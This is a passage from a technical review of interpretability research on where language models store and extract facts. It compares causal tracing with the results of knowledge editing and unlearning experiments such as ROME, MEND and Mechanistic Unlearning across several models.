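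Some heads may also store part of the fact. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's value and output matrices into one map from input tokens to output tokens, and checked whether it mapped any token in the subject's name to the answer. In 30.2% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten outputs for such a token. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings appeared in 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

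If a head at the extraction site maps "Eiffel" to "Paris" in its own weights, an MLP edit at the subject has to overcome both that mapping and the old content of the subject's vector. It is uncertain how often heads store such mappings, because the check used raw token embeddings, whereas a head in layer 30 receives vectors that 29 layers have already changed.

### Subject, relation and mixed heads

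Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined individual heads at the final token, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so its direct contribution to the score of an answer $a$ splits by token. Apart from a normalization factor, the contribution from token $j$ is

$$c_j = \alpha_j\, w_a^T W_O W_V h_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $h_j$ the vector at token $j$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ the head's value and output matrices, and $w_a$ the row of the model's output matrix for $a$. Chughtai and colleagues added up the contributions from subject tokens and from relation tokens, averaged them over prompts with the same relation, and sorted the heads by the ratio.

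- A subject head gets more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. It extracts certain attributes of the subject whatever the question is. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads still raise the score of "basketball".
- A relation head has the opposite ratio. Asked for a country, it raises the scores of many countries and hardly responds to which subject the prompt names.
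- A mixed head falls between these limits. It takes the right attribute from the subject and a range of plausible answers from the relation.

MLPs at the final token also raised the scores of a range of answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one. The model adds these contributions, and the correct answer scores highest because both the subject and the relation support it. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", subject heads might raise France, Paris and iron, while relation heads raise France, China and Pakistan. This is close to the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues, except that here MLPs have already enriched the subject vector that the heads read.

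Changing the subject's vector can affect subject heads and mixed heads, but relation heads barely respond to the subject. Editing a relation head to favour Italy would push the model towards Italy for every landmark. A subject head that always extracts locations will promote Rome if the edited vector for "Tower" contains Rome, even when the question is about the designer.

The sorting has limits. Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset and counted a prompt as answered correctly if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. The factor of ten used in the sorting is a convention. The formula measures only what a head adds directly to the final scores, not what later layers compute from its output.

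That indirect route can carry nearly all of the effect. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts whose answer depends on a time given in the prompt. Inserting the attention signal that carries the time to the final token into a run with a different time recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in scores between the two answers. When the MLP outputs at the final token were held fixed, the same insertion recovered at most 1%. For these facts, late attention supplies information that late MLPs turn into an answer, so the extraction site can't consist of heads alone.

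### Early attention in Qwen and other newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models from 2019 to 2023. Liu and colleagues, who built IntAttn-Edit, traced the newer Qwen2.5-7B over 1,000 prompts. MLP outputs again had their largest effect in the middle layers at the last subject token. The effect of attention outputs peaked in about layers 1 to 5, at the middle and last subject tokens, then dropped quickly. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention stores facts alongside the MLPs.

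This early attention writes to the subject tokens, while the extraction heads, which pick out the answer, write to the final token in the middle and late layers. An editor that changes attention in layers 1 to 5 is therefore working near the storage site, and its success or failure doesn't show whether editing the extraction heads would work.

Early attention could also have a large effect without storing any facts, because it gathers the pieces of the subject's name. Restoring the clean attention output at "Tower" brings back the missing "Eiffel", which can let the model recover the answer. Meng and colleagues found that early attention had a stronger effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might store more in these models, but also that models with fewer layers must combine the whole name within one or two layers.

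Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models using three methods, which disagreed about early attention in Qwen. When they restored outputs in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attention in the early layers at the last subject token had a large effect, unlike in GPT-2 XL or LLaMA-3.2-1B. When they severed the layer where each component's effects were most concentrated, the indirect effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell by only 8.25% for attention, compared with 83.55% for the MLP. When they set outputs to zero over five layers at a time, removing early attention in Qwen sharply reduced the share of subject-related words the model produced.

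Choe and colleagues trust the last test most, and conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention. But early attention could also produce these results by gathering the subject's name into its last token. Severing hardly detects this kind of attention, because the other name tokens are already noisy. Setting the attention output to zero does detect it, because the last subject token then lacks the rest of the name. The pattern also appears in LLaMA-3.2-3B, which showed no clear role for early attention under restoration but depended on it when Choe and colleagues removed it.

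Other recent traces mostly support a leading role for MLPs, with some contribution from early attention. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo traced LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so that 100% means full recovery. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 65–86% in LLaMA and 69–77% in Qwen, depending on the model's confidence in the fact. MLPs accounted for most of this early effect in both models, with a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports an early site and a late site, each involving both MLPs and attention, in every language model it tested.

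The clearest sign that attention and MLPs work together comes from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked words and can attend in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored combinations of its early layers. Restoring attention in layer 0 together with the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 recovered as much as restoring the entire early block, and neither part did so alone. This fits the idea that the model first assembles the name and then looks it up, though a diffusion model may not be a reliable guide to Qwen.

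Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs (experts) and uses a few of them per token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traced recall in this model and selected layer 44, which is outside the usual layers, for closer study. It found one expert there that repeatedly helped to restore the right answer, more than other active experts in the layer. Averaging over the whole layer would hide this expert's effect.

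### From activations to weights

Tracing and blocking can show that changing a certain activation changes the answer on a given prompt. They do not by themselves identify the weights that store the fact, because an activation can matter for several reasons. An MLP output may contain a newly retrieved attribute, such as a city, or it may convert information already present into a form that later heads can read. In either case, restoring the output would bring back the answer.

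Restoring and removing also measure different things. Suppose either of two components can supply Paris on its own. Restoring one fully recovers the answer, while removing one changes nothing. If the model instead needs both, restoring one has no effect and removing either loses the answer. A single score for a component's importance can't distinguish these cases.

Such redundancy appears to be common. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for small sets of layers that suffice to process a subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only the chosen layers process Merkel's vector and filled the skipped layers with vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates. They looked for a set that still gave "German" and from which no layer could be dropped without losing that answer.

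Across 2,000 facts per model, the sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input embedding as a step. Many sets skipped layers between steps. In 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen, the search also found a different set that worked, usually deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use these alternatives in an ordinary run. An edit that changes one set could still leave another that produces the old answer.

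The subject's vector also starts to influence other tokens before the vector is complete. In about half of the main LLaMA paths, later tokens had to read the subject at an intermediate layer of the path. An edit above that layer cannot change what those tokens have already read.

Even a well-supported location can be a poor guide to where an edit will work. In the diffusion model Dream-7B, Park and Jo found that two other localization methods ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.98. But the correlation between tracing and edit success across layers was only 0.33, because edits also worked in many layers where tracing found little effect. In LLaDA-8B, the correlation between tracing and edit success was 0.98. Among autoregressive models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing effects explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance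 in edit success once the edited layer was known. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the computation has to pass through, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

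## Running the same editor at different sites

Since tracing can't settle which weights store a fact, researchers have also edited different weights and compared the results. Meng and colleagues did this with ROME. They reasoned that middle MLPs store facts of this kind if changing one makes the model give the new answer to paraphrases without affecting other subjects. If so, the same edit should work less well elsewhere. The comparison is fair only if the editor stays the same at every site, but the best-known comparison changed the editor along with the site.

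### Tuning an attention layer in GPT-2 XL

In an appendix to the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL in its MLP and in its attention heads. For the MLP, they used ROME with its default settings. For attention, they used AttnEdit, which fine-tunes the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, the centre of the region where tracing had found attention to matter most. AttnEdit leaves the heads' output matrices unchanged and keeps every weight within 0.001 of its original value. They chose this limit after trying several, because a looser one might have raised the scores simply by spreading the new answer to unrelated prompts.

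After an edit with either AttnEdit or ROME, the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with Rome, but the two edited models differed on other prompts. For "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the AttnEdit model's output described it as a symbol of France, and the ROME model's output described it as the symbol of Rome. For "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the AttnEdit model gave "the Eiffel Tower" and the ROME model gave St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues plot the success, paraphrase and specificity scores without printing averages. They conclude, mainly from samples like these, that the attention edit only taught the model to repeat the edited sentence, which fits their view that MLPs recall a fact and late attention reads it out.

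The editor changed along with the site, though. ROME searches for an output vector that works after many random openings, then solves for the weight change. AttnEdit runs gradient descent directly on the weights, under a tight limit. Meng and colleagues' benchmark suggests how much this difference matters, because it includes fine-tuning of a single MLP layer with and without a similar limit. The scores below are for 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-2 XL, edited one at a time.

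| Editor (all on one MLP layer) | Edited prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 82.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 92.3% | 47.2% |
| ROME | 99.8% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning with a limit therefore generalizes poorly even in an MLP. The text samples show this too. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-J with a fine-tuned MLP still gave directions by the Staten Island Railway, whereas GPT-J edited with ROME mentioned the castle of Edinburgh. AttnEdit failed in the same way with the Eiffel Tower, but attention can't be the cause here because the edit was made in an MLP.

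The choice of layer is a second problem. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and the attention layers above and below layer 33 still read Paris from an unchanged subject vector. The failure is consistent with the three-step account, which predicts this. But the test doesn't show what would happen if an editor changed several extraction layers together, or the early attention that writes into the subject's vector.

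### MEND on attention and MLP matrices

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, made a better-controlled comparison with their editor MEND, which starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. If a matrix $W$ receives the input $u_t$ at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there, then the gradient for the whole matrix is $\sum_t \delta_t u_t^T$. MEND's trained network converts each pair $(u_t, \delta_t)$ into a new pair $(\tilde u_t, \tilde\delta_t)$, and the edited matrix is

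$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\sum_t \tilde\delta_t\tilde u_t^T,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. Each term is a column times a row, like ROME's update, but the sum runs over all tokens. MEND therefore does not have to put the edit at the last subject token.

Mitchell and colleagues train the MEND network on example edits, with a loss that rewards the new answer on a reworded prompt and penalizes any change in the model's predictions on an unrelated one. Training a MEND network for attention matrices therefore directly rewards edits that generalize, which AttnEdit's fine-tuning objective does not do.

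Mitchell and colleagues edited the same transformer blocks twice, once changing the attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and once changing the two MLP matrices. They measured edit success as the share of correct answers across the edited prompts and their rewordings combined. They measured damage as the rise in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) for the GPT models, and as the loss of accuracy on unrelated questions for the T5 models.

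| Model | Success, attention | Success, MLP | Damage, attention | Damage, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| T5-XL (2.8B) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| T5-XXL (11B) | 0.78 | 0.89 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

MLP edits succeeded more often in all four models and did less damage in the GPT models. Mitchell and colleagues report that MLP layers were also generally easier to edit with the other algorithms they tried, but they give figures only for MEND.

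These results don't show whether the attention edits failed in the way AttnEdit did, because the success score combines results on edited prompts and rewordings. If each test had one edited prompt and one rewording, a score of 0.63 could mean success on every edited prompt and 26% of the rewordings, or success on 63% of each.

The tasks also limit what we can conclude about facts from the table. Mitchell and colleagues tested the GPT models on Wikipedia passages, which the edited model had to continue with ten chosen tokens, so these edits had no subject or relation in the usual sense. Only the T5 models answered zsRE questions. T5 is an encoder-decoder model whose encoder reads the whole question in both directions, so its vector at the subject can already depend on the relation. The argument that an edit at the last subject token works for any later wording therefore doesn't apply to T5.

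The depth of the edits matters even more. Mitchell and colleagues edited the last three blocks of the GPT models and the last two blocks of each half of T5. In GPT-J, the last three blocks come long after layers 3 to 8, which MEMIT edits. When an MLP that late writes information at the subject, at most two attention layers remain to carry it to the final token, so much of the edit probably acts at the final token itself. The comparison shows that MLP matrices were easier to edit than attention matrices in the same late blocks, but it did not test edits at the storage site.

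Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the gap in edit success may arise because MLPs store more of the high-level concepts that an edit has to change, or because they give the editor more weights to work with. In a GPT block whose MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, the MLP has about twice as many weights as the attention layer. But GPT-Neo and GPT-J share this ratio, and the gap was 0.08 in one and 0.34 in the other, so the number of weights can't fully explain it.

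An architectural difference between the two models might contribute. GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP in its last block doesn't process the output of that block's edited attention, whereas GPT-Neo's does. The comparison did not test this explanation, and the two models also differ in other ways.

A small change to attention in the right heads can have a large effect. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts that state a false answer, which competes with the fact the model learned in training. The study multiplied the attention from the final token to the false answer's position in two heads of GPT-2 and three heads of a Pythia model. Before the change, the factual answer won in 4% of cases in GPT-2 and 30% in Pythia. Afterward, it won in 50% of cases in both.

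This was a temporary change to attention weights, not an edit to stored parameters. It also only had to make the model favor one of two answers that were already available, whereas a factual edit has to add a new one. Still, the result shows that late heads can determine which answer a model gives, and that selecting individual heads can matter. AttnEdit tuned all the heads of one layer together, so its failure could be due to a poor optimizer, a poor choice of heads, or the model storing the fact elsewhere.

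### Moving an MLP edit through the layers of GPT-J

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues, is the most thorough test of the opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. They kept the editor and the component fixed and varied the layer they edited. Meng and colleagues had averaged tracing and editing results over many facts and found that both favoured the middle layers. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two also agree for each fact. If they do, and tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, an edit to layer 5 should work better for the first fact.

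They used GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that it already completed correctly, and edited one fact at a time with ROME at nine of the 28 layers. By their tracing, many of these facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They measured edit success with a rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

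where $p$ is the probability of the new object. An edit that raises Rome from 2% to 98% scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. To measure tracing, they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time and took the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there.

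Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score from the edited layer and the tracing effect, which is used to locate the fact. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

The 94.7% of variance that the layer explains may come almost entirely from the difference between the last layer and the rest. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, where an edit at the last subject token is bound to fail because no attention layer remains to carry it to the final token. If ROME scored about 98% at eight of the nine layers and zero at the last, that alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.31, and the paper's error figures imply a total of about 0.32. Scores at the other eight layers differed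 so little that there was almost no variation for tracing to predict.

The paraphrase scores are a better test because they vary more within each layer. For ROME, the edited layer explained 27.9% of the variance in these scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. So the weak relation between tracing and editing isn't just a result of near-perfect rewrite scores. The rewrite scores do show that ROME could insert a false answer at almost any depth of GPT-J, including layer 25, so its success at layer 6 is weak evidence that layer 6 stored the true answer.

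Tracing might still be useful for other kinds of edits. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the task, shown below with ordinary editing, which they call Error Injection. The four editors were ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning at one layer and at five. The third column gives the range across these editors, and the last column gives the largest gain for any editor.

| Editing problem | What the edit must do | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing adds |
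|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Replace the true answer with a false one | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Lower the probability of the true answer | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Raise the probability of the true answer | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer although noise hides the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

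Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, but only when the editor was fine-tuning, where it added 2.7 points at one layer and 3.2 at five. With ROME and MEMIT it added less than one point. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it closely resembles tracing because both involve recovering the right answer from a noisy subject. Fact Amplification has the same target answer without the noise, and tracing helps less there, so Hase and colleagues attribute the link between tracing and editing success to the noisy input. Even for Fact Forcing, editing the same early or middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

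Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in the fewest layers, and tracing added only 0.2 points. This makes it less likely that their result arises only because a fact spreads over so many layers that any edit changes part of it. They found much the same with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE questions, with tracing effects from the last subject token only, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. The best MLP layer to edit therefore need not be the one where tracing locates the fact. They edited only MLP layers, so it remains unknown from these experiments how an attention edit would compare.

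### Overriding a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by overriding information from other layers. For example, if several layers together add 3 units for Paris, another layer that adds 5 units for Rome will outweigh them, wherever it sits among them, as long as later heads can read both. They leave this hypothesis to future work and find it surprising, because later layers depend on earlier ones and swapping whole layers badly damages a transformer.

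On this view, tracing finds vectors that carry enough information to bring back the answer, while editing finds places where a change can alter it. Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, since it pointed to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But they note that nobody had checked this choice of token fact by fact, as they had done for layers.

The models edited above date from 2019 to 2021. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats part of the comparison on the newer Gemma-2-2B. It applies MEMIT to the same 1,000 CounterFact records at eight bands of layers, with one fact per edited model. Its other experiments use layers 3 to 10, where tracing showed the largest gap between severing the MLPs and severing attention. The comparison across bands uses averages over facts, as Meng and colleagues' did, so it doesn't test the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J. It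 also doesn't include edits to attention. Park and Jo's layer-by-layer comparison in two diffusion models gave mixed results.

### Grammar edits and one-way facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question whether a successful MLP edit changes a fact at all. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, they examine the claim that MLP weights store facts as a kind of key-value memory. They argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words follow which, and that an edit changes one such pattern.

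Niu and colleagues draw part of their evidence from grammar. They used an older editing method, by Dai and colleagues, that looks for a handful of MLP neurons behind a fact and changes their activity. In BERT, an early language model that fills in masked words, they found one neuron for the singular determiners "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made many plural words less likely. It also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but appears more often with plural ones. The method located grammatical number about as sharply as facts, so this sharpness isn't specific to factual knowledge.

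Even a sharply localized edit can be weak, because the edited neurons influence the answer but the rest of the model usually determines it. Suppressing these neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues cite a success rate of only 1.66% for the same method on facts from CounterFact in GPT-J.

ROME is much more effective, so Niu and colleagues ran harder tests on it in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. One test checks symmetry. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with Canada. Another test uses synonyms. If an edit changes the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist.

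| Model | Test | Edited prompt | Related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, "capital of" | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, "capital" | 99.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | Field to occupation | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Symmetry, "capital of" | 100% | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Symmetry, "capital" | 100% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field to occupation | 100% | 58.4% |

A defender of MLP storage can reply that a memory of facts may store them in only one direction, and such a memory would fail the symmetry test just as badly. The edit's key comes from "Canada", which does not appear in the prompt "Rome is the capital of", and Meng and colleagues noted that each direction needs its own edit. The test is also somewhat unfair, because Rome is still the capital of Italy after the edit, so "Italy" is still a true completion.

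The occupation test is harder to dismiss because its prompt has the same subject, "Anaxagoras", so it produces the edited key and makes the new vector available to later heads. Yet the model often fails to infer from the edited field, linguistics, that Anaxagoras was a linguist. ROME used gradient descent to find a vector that produces the word "linguistics" after the edited prompt, and this vector apparently need not contain everything the model associates with being a linguist. The failure shows a limit on what ROME writes, but it does not show what the MLP held about Anaxagoras before the edit. The model may have stored his original field in a form that lets it answer questions about both his field and his occupation.

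Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on grammatical agreement and found that the separate early and late sites disappeared. They report that many individual facts also lack this separation. They agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to editing. Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a mechanism may not show how best to change a model's behaviour, whereas Niu and colleagues argue that the mechanism was incomplete, because ROME edits only MLPs although its own theory gives attention a part in recall. They call for editors that work on the whole circuit behind an answer, but did not build one or edit any attention weights.

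## Training only the lookup layers or only the extraction components

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) come closest to comparing the storage site directly with the extraction site. They make the same edits to the same model by gradient descent, changing a different set of weights each time, and then test how much of the old fact remains. One set consists of "fact lookup" MLPs, which add attributes to the subject's vector and so correspond to the storage site. None of the sets contains only the extraction site. The rival sets come from methods that rank components by their effect on the output, and these methods select extraction components along with others.

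### Choosing which components to train

The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two groups of facts. The first covers 1,567 athletes who play football, baseball or basketball. The second contains CounterFact facts for which the model gives the right answer a probability above 50%.

For the athletes, Guo and colleagues used logistic regression probes to find the lookup layers. Each probe predicts an athlete's sport from the model's activations at one layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, which suggests that these layers add the sport to the athlete's vector. Some attention heads in this range also affected the probes, but Guo and colleagues left them out because these heads may only gather the parts of the athlete's name.

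CounterFact answers are too varied for such probes, so the lookup layers are found by path patching, which corrupts the signal along a single route between two components and measures the change in the model's final scores. The first pass finds the extraction components, which are the heads and MLPs that directly affect the gap in score between the right answer and a wrong one. The second pass finds the lookup layers, which are the MLPs that affect this gap through the extraction components. In Gemma-2-9B, the lookup layers were 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17, according to the first version of the paper.

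The alternative methods are causal tracing and attribution patching, which is a faster approximation of causal tracing. Both rank a component by its total effect on the answer, regardless of its role. Guo and colleagues expected this to favour the components that write the answer over lookup MLPs, whose work is spread across many layers. In Gemma-7B both methods did favour late MLPs, but in Gemma-2-9B causal tracing also selected some of the lookup layers. The table shows what each set contained for an edit of 16 CounterFact facts.

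| Weights allowed to change | Extraction heads (27 million weights) | Extraction MLPs (1,028 million) | Lookup MLPs (1,130 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Causal tracing | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Attribution patching | 50% | 60% | 9% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The causal tracing set therefore contained more lookup weights than extraction weights. Attention heads make up less than 3% of the extraction weights, so the experiment mainly compares MLPs at different depths. It provides little evidence about the effect of editing only the extraction heads.

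Guo and colleagues set the cut-offs so that the lookup set, the traced sets and a randomly chosen set had the same number of parameters. They also trained randomly chosen MLPs and versions of the traced sets restricted to MLPs.

### Training and multiple-choice tests

Every set was trained with the same kind of loss,

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

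The first term rewards the new answer, the second rewards correct answers to other facts from the same dataset, and the third rewards ordinary text prediction. Training ran for 50 iterations on each set of facts, except in a sequential version of the CounterFact task. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for the lookup layers, the causal tracing set and the whole model, using only scores in the training format. For each remaining set of components, they used the settings from whichever of these three it most resembled.

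In that format, it hardly mattered which weights were trained. With 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B and the best learning rate for each set of weights, training the lookup layers, the causal tracing set or the whole model gave at least 99.9% accuracy on the new answers. Accuracy on facts that should not change was between 98.0% and 98.8%.

The scores below are for 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B and come from the first version of the paper. In every row, the old answer had disappeared completely in the training format, but results differed between the sets of trained components when the question became multiple choice. MMLU is a broad exam-style test of general knowledge.

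| Weights allowed to change | Old answer, multiple choice | Old answer, paraphrase | Neighbouring facts correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 29.5% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 69.1% |
| Causal tracing | 48.1% | 3.2% | 73.6% | 69.2% |
| Attribution patching | 94.4% | 28.6% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Random | 65.1% | 15.9% | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| All MLPs | 39.0% | 8.3% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Whole model | 41.1% | 10.4% | 74.6% | 68.2% |

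Paraphrase tests don't distinguish editing the lookup layers from editing the components found by causal tracing. Guo and colleagues give these tests less weight because a paraphrase has the same answer string as the original prompt and may use the same extraction components. Multiple-choice tests distinguish the two clearly, but with four options, a score of 29.5% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. This score shows that the model no longer favours the old answer, but it doesn't show that the model has adopted the new one.

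The later version therefore also counts how often the model picks the new answer. The lookup edits led every other set by more than 40 percentage points on this measure, averaged over all three models, with 16 or 64 edited athletes. They also led on CounterFact. When the task was to move every player of one sport to golf, most sets performed about equally, though the lookup layers did slightly better in multiple choice.

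### One athlete, from football to golf

In the first version of the paper, Gemma-7B was trained to give golf as the sport of 16 athletes, including the American football player Walter Payton. The training prompt for Payton was "Fact: Walter Payton plays the sport of", preceded by an example in which Tiger Woods plays golf.

On the three-step account, layers 2 to 7 add football to the vector at "Payton", and later components carry it to the final token. If gradient descent can change only the lookup MLPs, it has to alter what the later components receive. Any later component that reads Payton's sport may then receive golf, whatever the format of the question. If gradient descent can change the late components instead, the vector at "Payton" can still carry football while those components change to produce golf for this particular prompt. A multiple-choice question may rely on other late components,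 which still read football.

Late components could also learn a shortcut, which is to copy the word "golf" from the Tiger Woods example in the prompt. The later version removes this shortcut for edits to individual athletes by assigning each athlete one of the other two sports.

Guo and colleagues report scores for the whole group, not for Payton alone. In multiple choice, the model still chose the old sport in 10.8% of cases after the lookup edits and in 94.5% after training the causal tracing set. This comparison is unfair because the first version used one learning rate for every set. The causal tracing model still gave the old sport 58.6% of the time in the training format, so it had not learned the edit.

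Training all the MLPs is a better comparison because it did remove the old sport in the training format. The old sport remained in 16.6% of multiple-choice answers, not far above the lookup figure, but the MMLU score was 57.4%, compared with 61.1% for the lookup edits. In this comparison, training only the lookup layers did more to protect the model's general abilities than to make the edit carry over to a new format.

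In a relearning test, Guo and colleagues then briefly retrained each edited model to give the correct sport for Payton and another football player, DeForest Buckner, and checked its answers for all 16 athletes. If an edit had only made shared late components suppress the true sport, this retraining could also restore the other athletes' sports. It should have little effect on them if the edit had changed each athlete's own vector. Accuracy on the original sports recovered substantially in every model except the one with edited lookup layers.

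This result is also hard to interpret because the edits were incomplete. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that gains from relearning are hard to interpret when models start at different accuracies, and the causal tracing model still had more than half of the old answers when relearning began.

### Relearning and probes after tuning

The later version repeats the test with tuned learning rates. Guo and colleagues retrained each model for 20 iterations on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing gave the old answer up to 63% of the time, compared with about 20% for lookup-edited models. Random guessing among three sports would give the old answer about 33% of the time, so the lookup-edited models probably still gave the new sport for most athletes.

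This result is better evidence against the traced sets than for the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues describe the whole model, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs as competitive with the lookup layers on relearning. The test also distinguished between the sets only for edits to individual athletes. On CounterFact, no set recovered more than 7%. When the edit covered a whole sport, every set recovered completely, which is expected because half of the basketball players are enough to teach the model the answer for the rest.

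Guo and colleagues then used probes to test whether the edited models still represented the old sport. They trained the probes on athletes whose sport had not changed and applied them to the edited athletes. In the traced models, the probes found the old sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. In the lookup-edited models, they found it least often, and the new sport appeared earlier than in any other model. This pattern was clear in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, but in Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as training the lookup layers.

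Part of the difference follows from the design, because changing a late layer can't alter the activations of earlier layers. A probe on those earlier layers must still find the old sport. The lookup layers for this task were also chosen using probes, so probing is a less independent test than relearning or multiple choice.

In another test, the experimenters optimized extra input vectors at the end of the prompt to bring back the old answers. For individual athletes in Gemma-2-9B, this recovered over 60% of the old answers from the traced models and under 40% from the models edited in the lookup layers, in all MLPs or throughout. It recovered little in most other settings.

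### Other explanations for the lookup advantage

Guo and colleagues matched the number of trainable weights, so it doesn't explain the lookup layers' advantage over the traced sets. They also ran a version in which training could only set selected weights to zero, which let them compare edits of equal size. The lookup layers again did better in multiple choice, but there was no significant difference on paraphrases or neighbouring facts. In an earlier workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), they found that automatic selection needed smaller edits but gave much less robust results.

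Guo and colleagues take the zeroed weights as evidence that output-based methods mostly alter extraction, but their counts for CounterFact support this only modestly. With about 6 million weights set to zero, the causal tracing edit removed 0.15% of the extraction MLP weights and 0.13% of the lookup MLP weights.

A higher learning rate doesn't seem to explain the lookup layers' advantage on athletes either. In the 64-athlete task, the causal tracing set had a higher learning rate than the lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and the same rate in Gemma-7B.

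The result depends on which MLPs are trained, not just on training MLPs instead of attention, because old answers also returned readily when Guo and colleagues restricted the causal tracing set to MLPs. But they did not train equally early components that play no part in lookup. The lookup edits may therefore last because those layers store the fact, or because they are early enough for the change to reach nearly all later components.

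The athlete facts are also an unusually convenient case. They involve one relation and three possible answers, so a single range of layers can work for every fact, and researchers can check that range by hand. On CounterFact, which covers many relations, the lookup layers kept their advantage in multiple choice, but relearning tests could not distinguish between the sets of components.

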